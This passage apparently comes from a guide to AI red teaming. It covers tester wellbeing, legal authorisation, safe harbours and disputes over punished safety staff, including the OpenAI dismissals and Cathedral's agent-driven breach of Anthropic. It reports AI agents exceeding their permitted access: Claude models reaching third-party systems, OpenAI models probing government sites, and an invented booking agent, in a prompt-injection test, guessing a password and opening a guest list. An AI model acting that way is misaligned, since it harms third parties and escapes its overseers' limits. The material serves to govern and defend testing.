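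Testers must be able to tell counsellors what happened. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may otherwise describe the work too vaguely for the conversation to help. The company should clear the counsellors in advance and name them in the agreement as people testers may speak to. Information about the counselling also mustn't reach the company. Some moderators avoided counselling because they feared their employer would hear about it, and others because they didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. An outside practice that has treated moderators or police officers, and that sends invoices without names, would largely address both concerns.

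All 67 respondents in the Zhang study had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. One interviewee reported that the sessions were "not for vendors"; excluding vendors is a poor way to save money. Gillespie and colleagues mention organisers of a public red-teaming event who concluded that it had been safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists. But people may stay away because of stigma or lack of time. Given the results for moderators, paid time with colleagues who do the same work deserves at least as much of the budget as professional support.

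Care should continue after people leave, because reactions can outlast the job. One respondent could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts involving crimes against children or severe violence. A company could offer a year of counselling to everyone who has handled severe material, including contractors, though this is also untested.

### Six testers, two weeks

Hazel, an invented company, is testing an image and text generator. The product unit has asked for 40 hours of work with severe material over the next fortnight. The red team's leader has set these rules:

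- A session lasts two hours, with a break halfway, and testers work in pairs.
- Nobody does more than two sessions a week, or sessions on consecutive days.
- Nobody gets the same topic twice in a row.
- Fridays are free of severe material, so that people don't go straight from it into the weekend.

Six testers could do 24 sessions in two weeks, or 48 hours. Ben is on leave in the second week, which removes two sessions. Femi joined last month and does only one a week, which removes another two. That leaves the 40 hours the product unit wants, but the leader schedules only 32 and keeps eight in reserve in case a repair needs an urgent retest or someone has to stop. Elif has declined to work on sexual violence.

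| Day | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana and Ben: sexual violence | Ana and Elif: graphic violence |
| Tuesday | Carl and Dora: graphic violence | Carl and Femi: sexual violence |
| Wednesday | Ben and Elif: extremist role-play | Ana and Elif: extremist role-play |
| Thursday | Dora and Femi: extremist role-play | Carl and Dora: graphic violence |
| Friday | None | None |

Over the fortnight, Ana, Carl, Dora and Elif each spend six hours on severe material, and Ben and Femi each spend four. The topic Elif refused goes to four other testers, once each. All six testers spend the rest of their time on ordinary security tests, retests and reports. Each tester also takes half an hour after every session to leave the role, for a total of eight tester-hours, or one person's working day.

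The cap of four hours a week is a guess. It is far below the 15-hour median in the Zhang study, but that figure included time spent on milder material. The leader should lower the cap if testers start sleeping badly, and needs some way to find out whether they are. Gillespie and colleagues caution that monitoring workers' wellbeing can turn into surveillance, and in a team of six, people may be identifiable even from an anonymous survey. The counsellor could ask the questions and tell the leader only whether the rota needs to change.

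The product unit will probably object to losing eight hours of testing. If the launch can't be delayed, the tests planned for those hours should go on the list of untested work that an executive must accept in writing. Adding the hours to the team's schedule would bring it to its limit, and the next urgent retest would push it past that limit.

### When findings change nothing

A rota won't relieve the discouragement of a tester who has reported the same flaw in three products. Research on social workers links compassion fatigue to feeling that one's work has little effect, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* predicts the same for red teamers, who always have new harms to look for. Workshop participants in the Zhang study readily recognised the related problems of feeling unappreciated and never learning what good their work had done. One interviewee said that people notice red teaming only when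 something goes wrong.

The tester in China who attacked the weather-forecasting system had a worse experience. Besides inventing disasters, his team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw, so it stayed open. Although the testers had done their job well, several managers hinted that their way of testing was unsustainable.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends telling testers which safety features resulted from their work, which is good advice for a company that fixes the flaws they find. The paper also suggests presenting red teaming as "bearing witness" to possible harm. This might give some people a sense of purpose, but it could seem insulting at a company that has just shipped a known flaw without explanation.

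The leader should meet the testers within two weeks of every launch and go through each serious finding, covering what the company decided, who decided it and why. It helps if the executive who accepted a risk comes to explain that decision. Testers may still disagree, but an honest reason is probably easier to accept than silence. A tester who has had several findings rejected in a row could work next on a product whose engineers fix problems quickly.

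Sometimes the leader has no good reason to give the testers. The leader then has to take the matter to the board's risk committee and tell the testers that this has been done. Offering the testers a resilience course instead would treat the company's failure as a weakness in them.

### Leaving or staying

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had left the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying that his colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where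 layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A week later, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which gives its reply some support. But better monitoring doesn't address Robinson's complaint about pace. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese account of the essay, he wrote that staff who were always sprinting seldom had a chance to consider major changes, and he concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from outside.

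Robinson wrote about tests rather than attacking models himself, and none of these reports suggests that disturbing material or exhaustion drove him out. He was still advertising for a safety transparency editor on 10 September, less than a month before he left, so a red team's leader shouldn't assume that someone who is recruiting is content.

Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. A tester who stays at a frontier AI company may be making the same mistake. Each small repair feels like progress, and the tester's presence can make the company look more careful than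 it is.

The main argument for staying is that employees have better access than outsiders. If everyone who worries about safety resigns, the companies will still train models, probably with testers who object less. Internal tests can also stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson argues for outside pressure, but outsiders often depend on insiders to know what to press for.

Testers who leave a company can continue the work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join the outside evaluator METR, where he would have less access but no AI company would decide whether he was promoted. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

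Much of the disagreement is about whether a particular person's work changes what the company does, and whether a replacement would do it as well. Testers are badly placed to judge this because salary and pride both give them reasons to stay. They can guard against this bias by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company shipping without responding to two critical findings in a year, and giving the note to a friend who works elsewhere. Bengio's appeal also has little bearing on someone who tests a bank's customer-service assistant.

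When a tester decides to leave, their leader shouldn't try to talk them out of it. Someone outside the leader's reporting line should ask the tester why they are leaving and whether any finding went unanswered. Every open finding needs a new owner before the tester's last day, because an awkward finding can easily disappear when a tester resigns.

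## Giving the testing itself legal cover

Testers do things that laws and contracts usually forbid, such as breaking into a system, extracting someone else's data or producing dangerous instructions. Their good intentions protect them less than many people expect. An employer can consent to attacks on its own systems but not on anyone else's, and some material is illegal to create even with consent. Before testing starts, the team's leader should work out whose permission each planned test requires. A lawyer should check the result, since the rules differ between countries and between American states.

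### Computers that belong to someone else

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer intrusion, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. An employee who attacks a test copy of the company's own email assistant is normally safe. But if the assistant fetches a page from a weather service or opens an attachment in a supplier's software, part of the attack runs on a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to the test.

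AI agents make this more likely because they choose some of their own steps. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached real third-party systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's models broke into or probed government websites, including Australian ones. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, most participants who used an agent also went outside the permitted scope. A tester can argue that the agent left the scope unintentionally, but the argument is weaker if the logs show that the tester noticed and let it continue. Courts seem to have had few chances to decide what counts as intent when software picks the target.

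In 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidance that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the guidance's definition, which requires that researchers access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. Most red-team work on security would fit. The guidance is for federal prosecutors, so it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also covers only security, so the paper widens the definition to include tests for other unwanted behaviour, such as hateful answers.

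### Terms that forbid attacks

Companies that sell access to AI models generally forbid customers to seek out harmful answers. According to Longpre and colleagues, the leading companies' terms prohibit independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks the terms or take legal action against them. The terms exist to deter misuse, but a careful researcher may send the same prompt as a criminal.

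This can affect a company's own red team too, because many products run on a model rented from another company. If Larch's bill-paying assistant uses one, the testers' attacks reach the supplier through Larch's account. The supplier's automatic monitoring might suspend that account and cut off Larch's customers. Larch should open a separate account for testing and get the supplier's written permission to attack the model through it.

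A breach of terms is less likely to lead to a federal prosecution than it once was. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the intrusion law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse access they already have. The supplier can still sue for breach of contract, though suspending the account is quicker and cheaper.

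### Images that nobody may create

No company can authorise its testers to create child sexual abuse material. American federal law covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and its obscenity provisions extend to some drawings. A narrow defence covers someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it doesn't protect a person who creates them on purpose. The law has had no exception for AI red teams, and a leader should assume it still has none unless a lawyer confirms otherwise.

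American teams must therefore test indirectly. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter in front of it refuses a request. They can also look for warning signs in harmless pictures, as Microsoft's staff did when MAI-Image-1 drew children nobody had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such methods imperfect. A filter may refuse every phrasing the testers try even though the model behind it could still produce the images.

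British companies are in much the same position. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concedes that the law blocks them from testing whether a model can produce abuse imagery, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or at least exposes them to serious legal risk if they do, so developers can't verify that their safeguards work. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase given in the factsheet implies that it identified 13 the year before.

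Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June, allow ministers to create a defence for people they have authorised to test technology for this kind of material. The defence could cover AI developers and charities, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation as a candidate. AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations, and will help the Home Office design the conditions.

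But the sections only give ministers the power to create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers don't appear to have made any by early December 2026, so a British tester who creates such an image today, even in a careful test, still commits an offence. Once the regulations exist, ministers will be able to attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. The UK government also wants the option of a criminal fine for authorised testers who break the conditions, given the nature of the material.

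The Act also contains a new offence that could affect red teams. Once section 72 comes into force, anyone in England or Wales who makes or adapts software for creating abuse images could face up to five years in prison. As of August 2026, it had no start date. The UK government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose. But red teams sometimes retrain a model to remove its safeguards and see the worst it can do. A team that did this to test for abuse imagery would come close to the wording of the offence and would need the testing defence.

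Every image team also needs a procedure for accidents, because a model may produce an illegal picture in response to an innocent prompt. The tester should stop, leave the file where it is and call a named lawyer. Sending the picture to a colleague for a second opinion may be another offence. The lawyer has to decide whether to delete, preserve or report the picture, since the law may require any of these.

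### Weapons information

A tester who gets weapons information out of a model may also not be allowed to share it. American export rules restrict certain technical data about weapons, and showing it to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same American office. Information that is already public is mostly exempt. The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design can be classified as soon as it exists, no matter who produces it, and nobody has settled how that applies to a chatbot's answer.

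A leader shouldn't expect chemists or biologists to know these rules, so a lawyer should review the questions before the test and confirm who may read the answers. The ordinary finding then records the kind and severity of help the model gave, while the prompts and answers stay in a restricted file. Testing on nuclear weapons is better left to the government. Anthropic has taken this approach since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, whose specialists already have the clearances.

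### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's state courts hired the security firm Coalfire to test their computers and buildings. Two of its employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, did the break-ins. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the client authorised five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At one building a state trooper found them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. Their contact at the courts found their business card on his desk the next morning and emailed to congratulate them.

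At the Dallas County Courthouse, they found a door unlocked late at night. They closed it, got past the lock to document the weakness, and set off the alarm. Then they waited for the police. Six officers checked their identities and papers and told them they were free to go. The two men stayed to answer questions, and when the county sheriff arrived, he had them taken to jail.

Prosecutors charged them with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, felonies that carried up to seven years in prison. The magistrate set their bail at ten times the usual amount, and later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known that the state had hired them. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass. They dropped the case at the end of January 2020 (Security Today, *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared*, 2020). The two men sued for wrongful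 arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the county agreed to pay them $600,000 (Diaz, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, 2026).

Diaz was their lawyer, so most of these details come from one side, and a settlement isn't a court's finding that the sheriff broke the law. De Mercurio and Wynn blame the sheriff's pride and local politics, while Security Today attributed the arrest to miscommunication between the police and the courts. The paperwork seems to have contributed. Ars Technica reported in November 2019 that the contract documents were ambiguous about the permitted hours, that one of the people named on the testers' letter didn't answer the deputies' call, and that another doubted the men had permission to break in. The state's courts were also using a building that belonged to the county, and the plan was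 to keep the test secret from law enforcement.

Coalfire (2019) publicly confirmed the contract a week after the arrests. In Diaz's account, however, the client, the state courts, hired lawyers and tried to distance themselves from the two testers, making the men look guilty. The courts also had legal immunity, so the testers couldn't hold them responsible. De Mercurio and Wynn add that Iowa later restricted this kind of testing.

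### What to put in the authorisation

An AI red team rarely picks locks, but it can run into every one of these problems. A single written authorisation should identify the testers, systems, methods and dates, and override any other paperwork. The signatures matter most, because the head of a product unit can authorise an attack on the product but not on the cloud company that hosts it, the supplier of its model or the customer whose data it holds. Each of them needs to sign or give separate written consent.

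The list of methods should include what testers may not do. "Adversarial testing" could mean anything from writing rude prompts to stealing passwords, and a tester who has to guess will either hold back or go too far. The document should also state how testers may use AI agents and which addresses an agent can reach, because an agent can try a forbidden method without being told to.

At least two emergency contacts should read the authorisation and agree to vouch for the testers before the test, and be reachable throughout it. Someone should ring their numbers the day before. Even if the test has to be a surprise, a few senior people at every organisation whose systems it touches need to know about it. Control teams play this part at European banks under DORA.

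The main rule for data is that testers collect only what they need to prove the flaw. Ten customer records prove a leak as well as ten thousand do, and one is often enough. The authorisation should specify where the evidence goes, who can open it and when the company will delete it.

The last protection, which companies often leave out, is a promise to pay for a tester's legal defence. It needs to cover criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and the company needs to pay the bills as they arrive, since few testers could afford to wait to be reimbursed. The promise should include contractors and continue after the tester leaves. The tester should have a separate lawyer, because it may suit the company's own lawyers to argue that the tester exceeded the authorisation. The promise can reasonably exclude deliberate violations if someone outside the product unit decides what was deliberate.

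An authorisation gives the police someone to call and makes it difficult for the company to claim later that it knew nothing about the testing, but even a perfect one can't make a crime legal or bind a sheriff.

### Outsiders and the promise not to sue

Independent researchers who test a released model usually have no contract with its developer. They can ask for a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or bans if they follow stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues called on the major AI developers to make two such promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect researchers from legal action if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect their accounts from suspension, because researchers who lose access can't continue their work even if nobody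 sues them.

Some researchers argue that fear of reprisal already distorts research. In their experience, people choose milder attacks, test text instead of more disturbing images, or share a serious flaw only with a few friends. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but applicants who know someone inside seem to do better, and others may never get an answer.

These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't measure how much research never happens. The paper's example of account suspensions also comes from work by one of its authors, Reid Southen. But the incentive is plausible, since a graduate student whose thesis depends on access to one model has good reason not to annoy its developer.

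Companies have reasonable objections, most obviously that criminals will call themselves researchers, and a rule against suspending researchers would then protect criminals too. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching would work well for professors but badly for a talented teenager without an institution. An appeal is fairer to the teenager, but company staff have to read it, and the access programmes may already get more applications than their staff can handle.

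Another objection is that publishing a flaw can help attackers even after the company has had time to repair it. In ordinary software, researchers often wait a fixed period, such as 90 days, for a repair and then publish. An AI company may have no complete repair by then, as with prompt injection, so publishing after the wait can help attackers as much as publishing immediately. But if researchers had to wait for a full repair, users might never hear about the flaw. A company also can't waive the rights of its customers or suppliers, so its promise always covers less than a researcher might assume.

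*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for the researcher. It also recommends that companies accept reports on a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for the researcher, and that a shared system pass each report to everyone it affects. Such a system would help because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others. Today a researcher may have to find the right contact at each company, follow different rules for each, and risk a ban from all of them.

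By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered researchers some legal protection through their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Most of this protection covered work on conventional security flaws rather than harmful answers, and Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid selected outsiders to attack their safeguards against biological weapons. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that its clients can adopt. Companies change their terms often, so researchers should save a dated copy before they start.

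### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute that month showed how much can depend on those rules. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. It ran AI agents against Anthropic under the bug-bounty programme and got in within 12 hours through other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and the most detailed account elsewhere is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

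Cathedral presents the result as a warning to American companies. It argues that if weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger one of the most advanced AI developers, defences have fallen far behind what attackers can now do. It says it followed best practice in security research and accessed as little data as possible.

Anthropic confirms that the researchers got into limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It says they didn't reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the outside tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access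 the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not truthfully disclosing everything it did inside the systems.

The two accounts are more consistent than their tone suggests. The 12 hours could easily refer to the agents' successful run, after days of failure elsewhere. Each company has a commercial reason to describe the breach as it does, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs customers to trust its systems. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but said many companies share this difficulty.

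His judgement supports Cathedral on the flaw but doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. An outsider would need the programme's exact terms and the agents' full logs to decide that. The route through other companies' software is legally the most awkward part, because Anthropic could permit attacks on its own accounts but probably not on its suppliers' products. A company running a bug-bounty programme should therefore specify whether suppliers' software is in scope, how much data a researcher may open, and what logs an agent must keep. It also helps to have different people judge the flaw and the researcher's conduct, because a company that is angry about a broken rule may otherwise take a serious flaw too lightly.

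### An agent that visits the wrong website

Willow, an invented British company, has built an AI agent that books hotels by browsing the web. Its red team wants to find out whether a malicious page can trick the agent into sending money or personal details to a stranger. The leader and the company's lawyer agree on this authorisation:

| Clause | What it says |
|---|---|
| Testers | Ines and Tariq, employees, and Mei, a contractor |
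| Signatures | Willow's head of security, the cloud host, the model's supplier and one hotel chain |
| Systems | The test version of the agent, 40 imitation websites and the hotel chain's booking site; the network blocks all other addresses |
| Permitted methods | Hidden instructions in web pages, forged confirmations and false prices |
| Forbidden methods | Guessing passwords, overloading a site, real payments and getting around the block |
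| Dates | 11 to 22 January 2027, weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00 London time |
| Supervision | A tester watches every run and can disconnect the agent |
| Emergency contacts | The red team's leader and the duty lawyer, by phone during all testing hours |
| Data | Invented customers only; encrypted logs, deleted after a year unless a legal matter is open |
| Defence | Willow pays for a separate lawyer from the first contact with police or a claimant, including for honest mistakes and after a tester has left |

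On the third afternoon, the agent follows a link on the hotel chain's site to a small guesthouse. The guesthouse uses the same booking system, so the network's block doesn't catch the new address. The agent tries a common password, gets in and opens a list of guests. Ines, who is watching, didn't ask it to do any of this.

She disconnects the agent, saves the logs and phones the leader. She shouldn't log in to the guesthouse's system to see what the agent did, however helpful that seems, because her own visit would be deliberate. The authorisation has an annex that lists who must hear about such an incident and when:

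| Deadline | Who must know | Who tells them |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The red team's leader | The tester |
| 15 minutes | The duty lawyer and the other testers, who stop their runs | The leader |
| 2 hours | The guesthouse | The head of security |
| Same day | The hotel chain, the booking system's maker, the cloud host and the model's supplier | The head of security |
| Next working day | The chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee | The leader |

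The head of security tells the guesthouse when the agent got in, which address it came from, what it opened and whom to call with questions. The guesthouse needs this quickly so that it can change the password. It may also have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach. Willow's lawyer decides whether Willow must also notify anyone, and who may open the logs, which now contain real guests' names.

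The lawyer may want to delay the call, because it amounts to an admission and the guesthouse could go to the police. Willow set the two-hour limit in advance to prevent that delay. A prompt and honest call is also the best evidence that the intrusion was an accident. The testers can resume only after someone has closed the gap in the block and the people who signed the authorisation have agreed to continue.

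If Willow's executives decide not to call the guesthouse, Ines will know about a breach that her employer is hiding. Her authorisation covers the test, but if she reports the concealment, she will have to rely on separate laws that protect people who report dangers.

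## Cases in which testers and safety staff say they were punished

Suppose Ines reports the break-in at the guesthouse and Willow's executives resent it. They would probably give her a poor review in the spring or move her to a minor product rather than tell her they are dismissing her for the report. Testers who have reported nothing also get poor reviews and transfers, so Ines could easily suspect retaliation but would find it hard to prove.

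### Forms of retaliation

Almost every form of retaliation resembles something that companies do for ordinary reasons:

| What happens | Ordinary explanation | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The tester broke a rule, or the company cut jobs | Colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs |
| Lost equity | The contract's standard terms | The company enforces the terms only against critics |
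| Poor review | The tester's work got worse | The rating falls just after a severe finding, while the work stays the same |
| Removed access | Tighter security | Only the person who complained loses access |
| Exclusion from projects | Normal rotation | The tester hears about design meetings afterwards |
| Damaging rumours | Office gossip | Managers repeat an accusation that the tester has had no chance to answer |
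| A dissolved team | Reorganisation | Nobody takes over the team's unfinished work |

Equity (shares in the company or rights to them) can make up much of a person's pay at an AI company, and staff often can't sell it freely. A company that can cancel shares or block their sale therefore keeps some power over employees after they leave.

Losing access to the model hurts testers more than it hurts most employees, because a tester without access can't reproduce a disputed failure, and the finding then looks weaker than it is. Rumours are also especially hard for testers to answer, because the details that would clear their names may be confidential.

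Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at large technology companies in which employees speak out, the company dissolves their team, and a spokesperson says the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. But companies also close teams for other reasons. In February, Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, with no sign in its account that this was a punishment. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist.

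### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety there. None of them appears to have belonged to a red team. Balesni, who came closest to being a tester, evaluated models for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) and had helped found the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

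Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two organisations that OpenAI had asked for an independent analysis.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, publishes an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raises |
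| 12 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises outside evaluators more access |
| During September | OpenAI's security team reportedly questions the three researchers and asks to see their phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses them, and the Wall Street Journal breaks the news |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader defends the company in an internal memo |
| 8 October | The three publish an open letter and individual posts |
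| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in a public statement |
| By 23 October | The Journal reports the phone checks and messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman |
| 13 November | The lawmakers' deadline for an answer |

#### What OpenAI says

In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. A week later, it said they had violated "clear" policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

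OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The internal memo of 7 October made the same point, and its author "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to keep outside evaluators inside OpenAI, preserve people's ability to monitor the most advanced models, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts under clear rules.

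OpenAI has given few details about what the three did. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026).

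An employer can have decent reasons for saying so little. A full account might reveal information the company wants to protect, further embarrass former employees or weaken the company's position in a lawsuit. But a brief account leaves outsiders with the company's conclusion and very little of the evidence.

#### What each researcher answers

Korbak says the company's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody identified the messages at fault or gave him the reason in writing. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They write that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood, and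 that METR could not have trusted the process without close communication.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any, and on X he called the dismissals "pretextual". He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, which required many conversations with outsiders. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, he checked with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. If so, the disagreement may partly be about whether he removed enough.

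Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny giving The Information its story about Astra, and say they don't know who did. They argue they had no motive, because the article hurt their efforts to persuade companies to limit models that people can't monitor. They also mention a rumour that someone shared a "board-level memo", an accusation nobody had ever put to them.

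#### Phones and disappearing messages

The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal summarized the Journal's later reporting in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). According to that summary, OpenAI treated the Astra article as a possible leak and tried to trace it. The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood Research. In September its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to show their Signal chats. The team reportedly found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time.

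Accounts differ on how many of the three did this. The Free Press Journal attributes the messages to "some" of them, while *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) doesn't make that distinction. The open letter appeared before the Journal's report on the phones and does not mention Signal.

The disappearing messages fit both sides' accounts, because someone leaking a secret would use them, but so do many people who work on sensitive subjects, in case their phone is stolen or hacked. Redwood was the other organisation OpenAI had asked to analyse the breach, so some contact with its staff would be unsurprising, though that wouldn't have entitled anyone to send it unrelated model designs. According to the Journal, the three had also campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems open to scrutiny, which could have given them a motive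 to leak or given the company a motive to get rid of them.

The Free Press Journal also places the dismissals just after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That order is wrong, since TechSpot dates the arrest to 9 October. Neither account connects the three researchers to the engineer.

#### The lawmakers' letter

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

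The letter is a request rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI can choose how fully to answer. In September, Casar (2026) called the company's reply to his August questions about its security incidents insufficient, partly because it left out logs he had asked for. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer to the October letter, and there is no public sign that the researchers have sued or that the company has withdrawn its accusations.

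#### Agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees at the start of October, citing their handling of information. Both say they want outside evaluators to keep working with the company. OpenAI hasn't publicly contested Korbak's role as METR's technical contact, and Wang admits opening the executive's email.

OpenAI and Balesni disagree over whether anyone broke a rule and whether the rules were clear enough to follow. Balesni also disputes OpenAI's claim that it acted because of misconduct, saying the company used misconduct as an excuse. Both could be partly right if the company punished a real mistake more harshly because of who had made it.

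OpenAI has not disclosed the policies it applied, the information it says the three mishandled, or what it found on the phones. It also has not named the people who made the decision or explained how it has treated other employees who did similar things. The researchers have not published the messages and documents they say were harmless, and confidentiality may prevent them from doing so.

### Four other disputes

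Red-teaming was not part of Shane Jones's job as an engineering manager at Microsoft, but in late 2023 he tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time and found that it would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally. In December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3, the model behind the generator. Jones says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post and never explained why. He deleted it, then took his complaint to US senators and later to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

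Microsoft told CNBC in March 2024 that it appreciated employees' testing and had robust internal channels for such reports. It had earlier said that the technique Jones reported did not get past its safety filters. Jones still worked at Microsoft when he went public and does not seem to have claimed that he was fired. His current position is unclear from outside. His complaint is therefore about being silenced. A company may regard such silencing as protecting its reputation or keeping a flaw from attackers until it can fix it.

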